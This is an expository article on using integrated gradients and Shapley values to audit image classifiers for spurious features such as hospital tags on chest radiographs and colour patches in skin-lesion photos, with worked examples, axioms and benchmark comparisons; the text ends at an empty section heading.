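# Integrated gradients and Shapley values for auditing image classifiers, and their limits for detecting spurious features

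## What is a spurious feature, and what does an audit look for?

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are two methods for explaining the output of an image classifier, a program (today almost always a neural network) that assigns an image to one of several classes. Both divide the classifier's numerical score for a class among the parts of the image. Integrated gradients does this pixel by pixel, using the score's sensitivity to each pixel. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory and are usually computed for regions, using the changes in the score as regions are added to the image in different orders. Both methods produce an attribution map, an image-shaped array of numbers that give the contribution of each pixel or region to the score.

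Auditors check whether a model is fit for use, and they read such maps for signs that it has learned the wrong thing. A network may detect pneumonia well because it recognises diseased lungs, or because it recognises the hospital that sent the most pneumonia patients. Auditors have looked for this kind of fault in many medical classifiers, including those said to detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs.

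### Scores, gradients and maps

A classifier works in layers. As Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, describe it, most of the network turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features, and a last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. The sum for class $c$ is the class score $z_c$, also known as a logit. It can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

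$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Take two classes, pneumonia and no pneumonia, with scores of 2 and 0. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither probability, since only the difference between the scores counts. Adding 1 to the pneumonia score alone lifts its probability from 0.88 to 0.95, but had that score stood at 6 to begin with, the same extra point would have moved the probability by less than 0.002. A map of the score and a map of the probability can therefore look different for the same image and the same network, and an auditor needs to know which of them is on the screen. (Where a patient can have several conditions at once, designers usually pass each score through a function of its own, the sigmoid, and the probabilities need not add up to one.)

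The gradient of a score is the list of its rates of change, one for each input number. The entry for pixel $x_i$, written $\partial z_c / \partial x_i$, is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter and the others stayed the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 entries, which software computes in one backward pass through the network. The gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the image. If a bright object has already pushed the probability almost to 1, small changes to the object barely affect the probability, so the gradient of the probability is close to zero even though the object determined the outcome.

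An attribution map is meant to show how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's score. Positive entries mark pixels that raised the score, and negative entries mark pixels that lowered it. Software usually overlays these entries on the image as a heat map. "Contributed" can be defined in different ways, and integrated gradients and Shapley values offer competing definitions.

### The hospital tag

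Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A pneumonia label appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Radiology technicians place a small metal token at the edge of the image to mark left or right, and these tokens often differed between hospitals. The token therefore predicts pneumonia in the pooled data, even though it has nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

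Such a token is a spurious feature, an image property that predicts the label in the collected data but has no meaningful connection to what the model should recognise. If a trained model relies on it, that reliance is a shortcut. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same distinction between a property of the data and a property of the model, and identifies two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, as when waterbirds appear more often against water, and others come from how the data were collected. The hospital tag is an example of the second kind, because it would predict little if both hospitals had contributed the same share of pneumonia cases.

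Ordinary testing does not expose a shortcut, because developers usually split one collection at random into training and test images, and whatever accompanies the label in the training images also accompanies it in the test images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a network trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the shapes moved. Rules based on shape, size or position all fit the original pictures, so no test on such pictures could have shown which rule the network used.

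The radiographs show how much a spurious feature can inflate a model's measured performance. A common measure of a diagnostic model is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient receives a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one; guessing gives 0.5. Zech and colleagues ranked the patients of both hospitals solely by their hospital's pneumonia rate and reached an AUC of 0.861.

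### Correlation, encoding and use

Three claims about a pneumonia classifier need different evidence: pneumonia is more common at one hospital, the network's features carry information about the hospital, and the network's pneumonia score changes with that information. Only the third describes a shortcut, but writers on the subject often conflate them.

Counting labels establishes the correlation. The usual test for encoding is to freeze a network that has learned to detect disease, discard its last layer, and train a new one to predict something else from the same features. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* did this with patients' age. Using the features of a network for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), the new layer predicted age with an average error of 11.9 years. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network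 trained from the start to predict age gave an error of 6.4 years, so the disease network encoded age, but weakly.

A network can encode a feature without using it for the diagnosis, as Glocker and colleagues argue. Suppose a network has two features, one for cloudiness in the lung and one for the hospital tag, and the pneumonia score gives them weights of 3 and 0. A new layer trained to predict the hospital from these features learns its own weights, so it can identify the hospital perfectly even though the tag has no effect on the diagnosis.

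In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether patient information that can be read from the features of six large pretrained networks is also needed to classify chest findings. A simple classifier could read a patient's sex from the features with an AUC of 0.942, yet removing that information lowered the AUC for chest findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the AUC for chest findings by 0.018, the largest drop among 24 patient attributes. The method removes only information that a weighted sum can recover, so a more flexible classifier could still read sex from what remained. It also retrains the disease classifier after the removal, so a small drop means that the classifier can do without the information, not that the original classifier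 ignored it.

Evidence that an image contains a cue can be mistaken for evidence that a classifier relies on it, as has happened with the hospital tag. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write that pneumonia networks rely on these metal tokens. But the heat maps in which Zech and colleagues saw the token came from a separate network, whose task was to identify the hospital. That network was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH radiographs, and the token is valid evidence for that task. The maps show that the images reveal the hospital, but they don't show whether or how the pneumonia networks used that information.

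Another experiment in the same study gives good evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network's AUC on new patients from the same hospitals was 0.739. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899. The lungs were no easier to read, so the gain must have come from recognising the hospital. At a third hospital group, in Indiana, the network trained on the unequal rates reached only 0.641, though the margin of error is wide because there were 39 pneumonia cases there. The experiment does not show that the network used the token, since it could have recognised the hospital by other means.

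### Coloured patches and skin cancer

A photograph of a skin lesion sometimes includes a coloured sticker for calibrating colour. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (2021), Nauta, Walsh and colleagues trained a standard network on images from a public archive where these stickers appear in 46% of the images of benign lesions and in none of the malignant ones. They then intervened, which means that they changed part of an image and measured how the output changed.

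They pasted patches into 361 test images of malignant lesions, leaving out images where the patch would have covered the lesion. The network recognised 88.6% of the cancers before the edit and 19.1% after it, so 69.5% of all the malignant images tested flipped to benign. (The paper describes this as a share of the images that the network had first classified correctly, but by the same figures about 78% of those flipped.) Filling the same spot with artificial skin caused no comparable fall, so the patch itself was responsible, not the loss of the skin underneath. No patient was misdiagnosed, but a clinic that used the network and put stickers next to suspicious moles would have risked missing cancers.

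Removing patches from benign images had a milder effect, flipping 21.1% to malignant. The comparison also shows why accuracy by group can mislead about causes. The network was right on 99.9% of benign images with a patch and 53.7% of those without. Painting out the patches lowered the first figure only to 78.8%, so the patch accounted for less than half of the gap. The rest probably arose because the patches had accompanied lesions that were easier to recognise as benign.

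The results of interventions can be ambiguous too. Nauta and colleagues retrained the network on images from which they had painted out every patch, and inserting patches still flipped the prediction for 33.5% of the malignant images. That network could hardly have learned that patches mean "benign", and they suspect that it reacted to an object unlike anything in its training data.

### What makes a spurious feature hard to see on a map

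A coloured patch is close to the ideal case for an attribution map because it is compact, visible, next to the lesion, and known to the auditor. Most spurious features lack at least one of these properties.

An attribution map shows where the evidence is, so the area a spurious feature covers affects how easy it is to see. A tag in the corner can produce one bright spot, but evidence spread over the whole image produces a faint glow that looks like noise or is invisible. Zech and colleagues divided each NIH radiograph into 49 squares and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough on their own for the network that classified radiographs by hospital to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

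People cannot see some features even when a heat map highlights their location. A slight blur, a scanner's signature or the traces of image compression have no outline. Geirhos and colleagues mention fine patterns, almost imperceptible to the eye, that networks use for classification. The study *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* found that networks could detect a patient's race from chest radiographs, and that body-mass index, an obvious candidate, explained little of this ability. A heat map over such an image shows the auditor a location without identifying the feature there.

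A spurious feature's position relative to the object causes a different difficulty. Heat in the corner of a radiograph is suspicious by itself, but heat over the lung looks reassuring, though it may come from a chest tube. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network for detecting that condition could learn to find the tube. Heat maps can also be misread when the feature lies beside the object. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) used another heat-map method to find the parts of a network that respond to the skin patches. They report that their measure missed one unit because its heat lay mostly outside the patch, though to a human observer the heat seemed to follow the patch's edge.

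Finally, a feature may be one that the auditor suspected beforehand or one that nobody had thought of. In a study by Zech and colleagues, a network distinguished emergency-department radiographs from inpatient ones without an error in 6,254 test images. The researchers noticed only afterwards that the two departments used different manufacturers' devices and that one set of images was stored with black and white reversed, although anyone who looked could have seen this. Attribution maps are potentially most useful for such unsuspected features, because an auditor can't test a feature by adding it to an image or removing it without knowing what it is.

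### The questions of an audit

An audit for shortcuts examines where in the image the evidence for a prediction lies, whether the output depends on that evidence, and whether the model would fail where the correlation is absent. Attribution maps can indicate the location. Testing for dependence requires an intervention such as Nauta's, and testing for failure requires images in which the spurious feature and the label no longer occur together.

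The standard measure of such failure is worst-group accuracy. The auditor sorts the test images into groups by combining the label with the suspected spurious feature, computes the accuracy in each, and reports the lowest. Le and colleagues did this for the skin images with a network called ResNet-18, inserting patches to create the group that the archive lacks:

| Lesion | Patch | Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
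|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | No | 6,314 | 3,158 | 0.92 |
| Benign | Yes | 5,526 | 2,763 | 0.99 |
| Malignant | No | 1,571 | 821 | 0.57 |
| Malignant | Yes (inserted) | 0 | 821 | 0.37 |

The average accuracy over all test images is 0.84, and the worst-group accuracy is 0.37. If the images within each group resemble those in the test, accuracy at a clinic would not fall below 0.37, whatever its mix of the four groups. Average accuracy hides the problem almost completely. Across the five networks that Le and colleagues tried, it ranged from 0.83 to 0.86, while worst-group accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.42.

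Low worst-group accuracy alone does not prove that a network uses a shortcut. The network in the table misses 43% of the cancers even without a patch, so the patch explains only the drop from 0.57 to 0.37. Low worst-group accuracy also does not mean that the task is too hard. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) tested networks on recognising blond hair in photographs, with the person's sex as the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 37.8% after ordinary training and 86.7% after training that directly targeted the worst group. The measure also requires someone to identify the spurious feature in advance.

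Even after these measurements, deciding whether a dependence is a fault takes judgement. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how researchers use the word "spurious" and found that few rely on a formal causal definition. Most object that a correlation is irrelevant to the task, that it will not hold on new data, that a human would not use it, or that it does harm. All four objections apply to the hospital tag, but only some apply to the chest tube. A network that detects tubes may work at every hospital that treats collapsed lungs, but it would be useless in an emergency department, where the patients who need the diagnosis do not yet have a tube.

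## How do integrated gradients divide a prediction among pixels?

An auditor who wants to locate the evidence for a prediction could start with the gradient and multiply it by the pixel values. This fails once the score has levelled off and the gradient has all but vanished. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients (IG) to solve this problem, which they illustrate with a network that has a single input:

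$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so $f$ rises at the same rate as $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. If the baseline, the reference input that represents the absence of content, is 0 and the actual input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. All of that increase must be attributed to $x$, the only input, yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0.

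### Adding up gradients along a line

IG measures the gradient all the way from the baseline to the image. For an image $x$, a baseline $x'$ and a score $F$, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image. With a black baseline, the picture gradually brightens from black to normal. Other baselines are possible, and the choice affects the map. The integral is the pixel's average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is how much the pixel's value changes from the baseline to the image.

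In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole increase in the output.

A computer replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. With four steps and the midpoint of each, it evaluates the gradient at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. The gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the attribution is again $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. Sundararajan and colleagues instead use the end of each step, which puts the points at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The function has a kink at $x = 1$, where software usually sets the slope of ReLU to 0. The gradients are then 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the attribution is 0.5, half the correct value. With forty steps, the same method gives 0.95.

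### Why the attributions add up

The attributions of all pixels sum to the score of the image minus the score of the baseline. This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the score at each point of the line. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

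Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x')$ on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right.

For example, suppose a two-pixel image has the score $F = x_1 x_2 + 2x_2$, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). On the straight line from the baseline to the input, both pixels equal $\alpha$, which rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2 = \alpha$, which averages 0.5, and the gradient for $x_2$ is $x_1 + 2 = \alpha + 2$, which averages 2.5. Each pixel's attribution is its average gradient times its change in value, which is 1 for both pixels. The attributions are therefore 0.5 and 2.5, and they sum to 3, the increase in the score. The gradients at the input itself are 1 and 3, which sum to 4, more than the increase.

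Integrated gradients (IG) satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. The attributions are therefore in the same units as the output. If the output is the probability of pneumonia and the attributions over a hospital tag sum to 0.3, IG attributes 30 percentage points of that difference to the tag. The probability would not necessarily fall by 30 points without the tag, and testing this requires an intervention, such as covering the tag and rerunning the model.

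### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues looked for properties that any good attribution method should have, because they found experiments hard to interpret. If a map highlights the corner of a radiograph, the model may be wrongly relying on that corner, or the map may be inaccurate. Deleting the highlighted pixels does not show which is true, since the score may drop only because the network was not trained on images with missing pixels.

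"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" states two sensitivity axioms. The first requires a non-zero attribution for a pixel if the image and the baseline differ only in that pixel and receive different scores. The plain gradient violates this axiom in the one-input example, while IG satisfies it because of completeness. The second, also known as the dummy axiom, requires an attribution of zero for any pixel that never affects the score. However, an attribution of zero does not prove that a pixel never affects the score, because IG gives zero to any pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline, however much the network depends on it.

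Linearity requires that if a score is a weighted sum of two networks' scores, its attribution map is the sum of their maps with the same weights. Symmetry applies to two pixels whose values can be swapped without ever changing the score. If the two pixels have the same value as each other in the image, and also in the baseline, they must receive equal attributions.

Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every possible input. IG satisfies this in theory because gradients depend only on the function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) illustrates a gap with the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The two pixels are equal along the whole straight line from baseline to input, where the function has no gradient,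 so IG is undefined. Software still returns an answer, but it depends on how the function is written. If the software sets the slope of ReLU at its kink to 0, writing the function as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_2$, while writing it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$ gives all the credit to $x_1$. Such ties can arise in real networks that take maxima over neighbouring positions, when part of the picture is perfectly uniform.

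### Is the straight line the only choice?

The derivation of completeness works for any smooth route from the baseline to the image. If $\gamma(\alpha)$ is the point reached at $\alpha$, the general formula is

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\, \frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Methods of this form are known as path methods, and different paths divide the same total differently. In the two-pixel example, raising $x_1$ first and $x_2$ second gives attributions of 0 and 3, because $x_1$ has no effect while $x_2$ is still 0. The opposite order gives 1 and 2. (Shapley values average over all such orders.)

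"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) claimed that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and completeness. It based this claim on a theorem from economics about how to share the costs of a project. It also claimed that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

Neither step holds as stated. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, the counterexamples to the first step come from a 2022 paper they wrote with Huang, and those to the second come from Lerma and Lucas in 2021. The 2017 paper itself shows part of the problem with the first step, since it notes that averages over several paths also satisfy the axioms. The economic theorem was proved for cost-sharing problems, which differ from machine learning in ways that were overlooked when the theorem was applied to networks.

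The second step fails because the symmetry axiom applies only to pixels that have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline. For two-pixel images, a method could follow the straight line when the pixels meet this condition and raise $x_1$ first when they don't. This method preserves symmetry but is not IG. For $F = x_1 x_2$ with the input (1, 2) and a baseline of zeros, IG attributes 1 to each pixel, while this method attributes 0 to the first pixel and 2 to the second.

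Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair both steps with additional axioms. For the first, they require that no pixel receive a negative attribution if moving pixels from the baseline towards the image can never lower the score. Together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, this leaves exactly the weighted averages of path methods whose paths never move a pixel backwards. (For networks built with ReLU, the result needs a further condition to exclude paths that run along kinks.)

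The second step adds affine scale invariance: changing a pixel's units must not change its attribution. This is reasonable for images, because the same pixel may be stored on a scale from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1. The method that raises $x_1$ before $x_2$ violates this requirement. Halving the scale of $x_2$ turns the input (1, 2) into (1, 1), where the method switches to the straight line and its attributions change from 0 and 2 to 1 and 1. Among path methods that never move a pixel backwards, only IG satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

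Their other characterisations do not assume a path method at the outset:

| Properties that single out IG | What the distinctive property requires |
|---|---|
| Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, no negative credit without a possible decrease, proportionality | If the score depends only on the sum of the inputs, credit from a zero baseline is proportional to each input's value |
| Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | An input with a gradient at least as high everywhere gets at least as much credit per unit of change, even when compared with another input of another model |
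| A fixed rule for products of powers, continuity | For $x_1^{100} x_2$ and a zero baseline, $x_1$ gets 100/101 of the total and $x_2$ gets 1/101; approximating a smooth function ever more closely must bring the attributions closer too |

The second row needs slightly stronger conditions for networks with kinks, and the third applies only to smooth functions. The mathematical case that IG is unique is therefore sound, but only for someone who accepts one of these lists of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality makes more sense for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists. None of the axioms involves training data or spurious features, so an attribution map can satisfy them all and still be hard for an auditor looking for a shortcut to interpret.

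### From the formula to a picture

The first step is to choose which number to divide among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues use the probability of the highest-scoring class. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses the class score before softmax, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) uses the logarithm of the probability.

The choice of which output to explain can determine whether a shortcut appears on the map. Suppose that a cloudy lung adds 2 to a network's pneumonia score, and that a hospital tag subtracts 2 from its score for no pneumonia. The image contains both features, while the baseline contains neither and has a score of 0 for both classes. The pneumonia score rises from 0 to 2, and IG attributes all of this increase to the lung and none to the tag. The probability of pneumonia rises from 0.5 to 0.98, and IG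 attributes half of this increase, 0.24, to each feature. An auditor who maps only the pneumonia score will therefore miss a shortcut that accounts for half the change in probability. If the auditor instead maps the difference between the two class scores, IG attributes 2 to each feature.

The user must also choose the number of steps, each of which requires one gradient computation. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of its correct value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference between the two scores, and adding steps if the two values don't match. In the one-input example, this check shows that the result of 0.5 is wrong. More steps are needed where the gradient changes abruptly. Martino and Tschiatschek point out that a score often rises over a short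 stretch of the line and then levels off, so a coarse sum has few points in the stretch where the score rises.

A map can pass this check and still be wrong, because errors in different pixels can cancel. For $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2$, the input (1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the correct attributions are 1 and −1. Approximating the integral with four steps, each evaluated at its end, gives 1.25 and −1.25. Each attribution is off by 25%, but the sum is still correct, at 0. It is safer to also double the number of steps and see whether the map changes.

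IG gives each pixel of a colour image three attributions, for red, green and blue, which Sundararajan and colleagues combine into one. Adding them with their signs keeps the map's total equal to the change in the score, but a pixel with +0.3 for red and −0.3 for blue then appears neutral. A coloured sticker beside a skin lesion, for example, could nearly disappear from the map. Adding the absolute values gives 0.6 and makes the pixel prominent, but the map no longer sums to the change in the score.

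It also matters whether a map shows the sign of each attribution. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues coloured positive attributions green and negative ones red on a retinal photograph. The edges of the lesions had positive attributions and the interiors had negative ones, which they took to mean that the network focuses on the boundary. A map of absolute values would have made the edges and interiors look alike. Some displays show only positive values, which is risky in an audit because a shortcut may work by lowering a score. For example, the stickers that made the skin-cancer network miss malignant lesions could have only negative attributions for the "malignant" score, and such a display would then leave them out.

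Finally, software converts the attributions to brightness. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* rescales every IG map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. When a map has both positive and negative values, the brightness that represents zero depends on the map's range. If the values run from −1 to 3, a pixel with no contribution appears at 0.25, and if they run from −3 to 1, it appears at 0.75. Rescaling each map separately also makes a map that divides a prediction change of 0.01 look as vivid as one that divides a change of 0.9.

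A few extreme pixels can leave the rest of a stretched map almost black, so many programs clip the values first, for instance by drawing the top 1% of pixels at the same full brightness. In a radiograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a tag of 10 pixels might contribute 0.05 per pixel and a lung area of 5,000 pixels 0.0001 per pixel, so that each contributes 0.5 in total. Without clipping, the tag's pixels are 500 times brighter than the lung's, and the lung seems to contribute nothing. With clipping at the top 1%, which is about 500 pixels, the tag and the lung are equally bright, and the tag is a speck beside the much larger lung. Adding up the attributions in each area shows that the two contributions are equal, which neither picture does.

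Once the sum has converged, adding steps should not change the heat map, but the map still depends on which class score is used, how signs and colours are treated, and how brightness is scaled. An auditor who doesn't know these settings can't tell what the map's dark areas mean.

### Changing the path

IG maps of photographs often look speckled. One explanation is that the gradient is erratic at some images along the straight line, which adds noise to the map. Most variants use a different path, so they keep completeness but divide the total differently among the pixels.

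*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) chooses the path one step at a time, moving only the pixels with the smallest gradients closer to their final values at each step. IG can process the steps for one image in parallel, but Guided IG cannot, because each step depends on the gradients at the previous one. Blur IG sharpens the image instead of brightening it, starting from a heavily blurred copy and gradually restoring the detail.

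Spectral IG also goes from coarse to fine, but without blurring. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use singular value decomposition to split the difference between image and baseline into simple patterns, and add the strongest first. They scored each method by recording the network's confidence as they restored pixels in order of attribution, then as they deleted pixels in the same order, and subtracting the second result from the first. On ImageNet photographs, with the network ResNet-18, Spectral IG scored 0.34, Blur IG 0.31, Guided IG 0.25 and plain IG 0.16. Computing a map took about 16% longer with Spectral IG than with plain IG.

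Other tests do not confirm the advantage of the older variants. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, the same subtraction for ImageNet and the larger ResNet-50 gives 0.27 for plain IG, 0.24 for Guided IG and 0.21 for Blur IG, which reverses the order. The benchmark also ranks eleven methods by six measures on three networks. Blur IG's average rank is worse than plain IG's on all three networks, and Guided IG's is better on only one. Two of the six measures have identical values throughout these comparisons, so the average counts the same result twice. Kim and colleagues used 200 steps and the benchmark used 50, and their networks also differ. The benefit of a new path may well depend on such settings.

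Salek and Enguehard bend the path according to the model's gradients to avoid regions where the score changes steeply. In their example, a photograph of black jets is compared with a black baseline. A black pixel never changes along a straight path, so IG gives the jets no credit, although they are what the network is meant to recognise. A curved path can brighten a pixel and darken it again, so the pixel can receive credit. Masking the most highly attributed pixels lowered the predicted probability more than with IG (0.27 against 0.21, averaged over different amounts of masking). However, the test covered only 100 images, because each took about 840 seconds, compared with one second for IG.

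They also claim to prove that the ideal version of their path prevents positive and negative attributions from cancelling. This can't be true in general. For $f = x_1 - x_2$, the input (2, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the gradients are 1 and −1 everywhere, so every path gives attributions of 2 and −1, which partly cancel in the total of 1. The negative attribution is not a defect here, since the second pixel lowers the score.

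In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek use the model's predictions to guide the path. Their method starts at the image and alters it step by step, aiming for equal probabilities for all classes. The auditor no longer has to pick a baseline image, but still needs the final altered image to interpret the attributions, because they sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the original image and the final one.

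A cleaner map may not be better for an audit. Kim and colleagues treat attributions scattered over background textures as noise to suppress, but a classifier may be using the background. Salek and Enguehard raise a similar concern that methods that keep the path among realistic-looking images may hide the particular model's biases.

### Pooling pixels into regions

XRAI, which Google researchers introduced in 2019, keeps the straight path but groups the resulting attributions by region. It divides the image into many overlapping segments of different sizes, following colours and edges, and adds up the IG attributions within each. It then builds a map by repeatedly adding the segment with the highest attribution per unit area. This ranks the regions, which are easier to read than scattered dots.

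Pooling works well for a compact object such as a hospital tag. Even if the segment around the 10-pixel tag in the radiograph above covered 200 pixels, its average attribution of 0.0025 per pixel would still rank it well above the lung. But positive and negative attributions within a segment cancel when pooled. A lesion with a positive edge and a negative interior, like those in the retinal photograph, could have a total near zero and fall to the bottom of the ranking, even though the network responds strongly to both parts.

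## How do Shapley values divide a prediction among image regions?

IG moves all pixels from the baseline to the image together. Shapley-value methods instead add the image's regions one at a time and record how much each addition changes the score. Lloyd Shapley published their formula in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. The family of methods that estimate Shapley values for a model's predictions is called SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations.

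### The value function and the formula

The value function $v(S)$ gives the model's score when only the regions in a set $S$ are present. Software computes it by filling all the other regions with substitute content and running the classifier. The choice of substitute content affects the map, and the user also chooses which score to use. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) uses the class score before softmax, while *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) uses a probability. The explained class stays the same for every set, even when the classifier would assign the partly covered image to a different class.

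For an image with a set $N$ of $n$ regions, the Shapley value of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The difference in brackets is the marginal contribution of region $i$, the change in the score when it joins the regions in $S$. The regions can be added in $n!$ orders, and the fraction is the share of those orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the region's average marginal contribution over all $n!$ orders.

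Take a chest radiograph with three regions: the lung, a hospital tag and the background. The pneumonia score is 0 with nothing present, 0.8 with the lung or the tag alone, and 0.9 with both. The background never changes it. There are six orders:

| Order | Lung adds | Tag adds | Background adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, tag, background | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Lung, background, tag | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
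| Background, lung, tag | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Tag, lung, background | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Tag, background, lung | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Background, tag, lung | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

### What the 0.45 means

If the auditor deletes the tag from this image, the score falls by only 0.1, from 0.9 to 0.8, so this prediction barely depends on the tag. If the auditor covers everything except the tag, the score is 0.8, so the tag alone can produce a high score. The tag's Shapley value of 0.45 is the average of 0.1 and 0.8, and it does not predict the result of either edit.

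Models that depend on the tag in very different ways can give it the same Shapley value:

| How lung and tag combine | Lung alone | Tag alone | Both | Shapley value of tag | Loss when tag is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is nearly enough | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Their effects add up | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why. It proves that Shapley values depend only on the differences $v(S) - v(N \setminus S)$ between the score of each set of regions and the score of all the regions outside it. These differences are the same in all three models because, ignoring the background, the lung alone scores the same as the tag alone, and the whole image scores 0.9 more than the empty one. The models differ only in the sums $v(S) + v(N \setminus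 S)$, which cancel out of the formula. The paper uses this result to speed up estimation, but for an auditor it also means that the map doesn't show whether the lung and the tag can replace each other or both are required.

A feature can have a positive Shapley value even when removing it would raise the model's output. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) asked volunteers to divide the credit for a sickness score that was 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, each adds 5 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. Yet removing the fever would raise the score from 2 to 5. The volunteers' answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with two rival methods.

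### The axioms

Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy completeness, symmetry, the dummy axiom and linearity for every value function. The dummy axiom and linearity mean the same as for IG, with regions in place of pixels. Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency, requires the regions' attributions to sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Symmetry requires two regions to receive equal credit if adding either one to any set that contains neither changes the set's value by the same amount.

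Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different list of properties. The distinctive one is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a region contributes at least as much as before to every set of other regions, the region's attribution must not fall. This helps when an auditor compares two versions of a classifier. If the tag contributes more to every combination of regions in one version, its attribution cannot be lower in that version.

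However, the formula gives a unique map only once the value function is fixed. Two auditors who fill removed regions differently have different value functions, and the axioms provide no basis for choosing between their maps. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) argues that some of the axioms are poorly suited to image data.

### From pixels to regions

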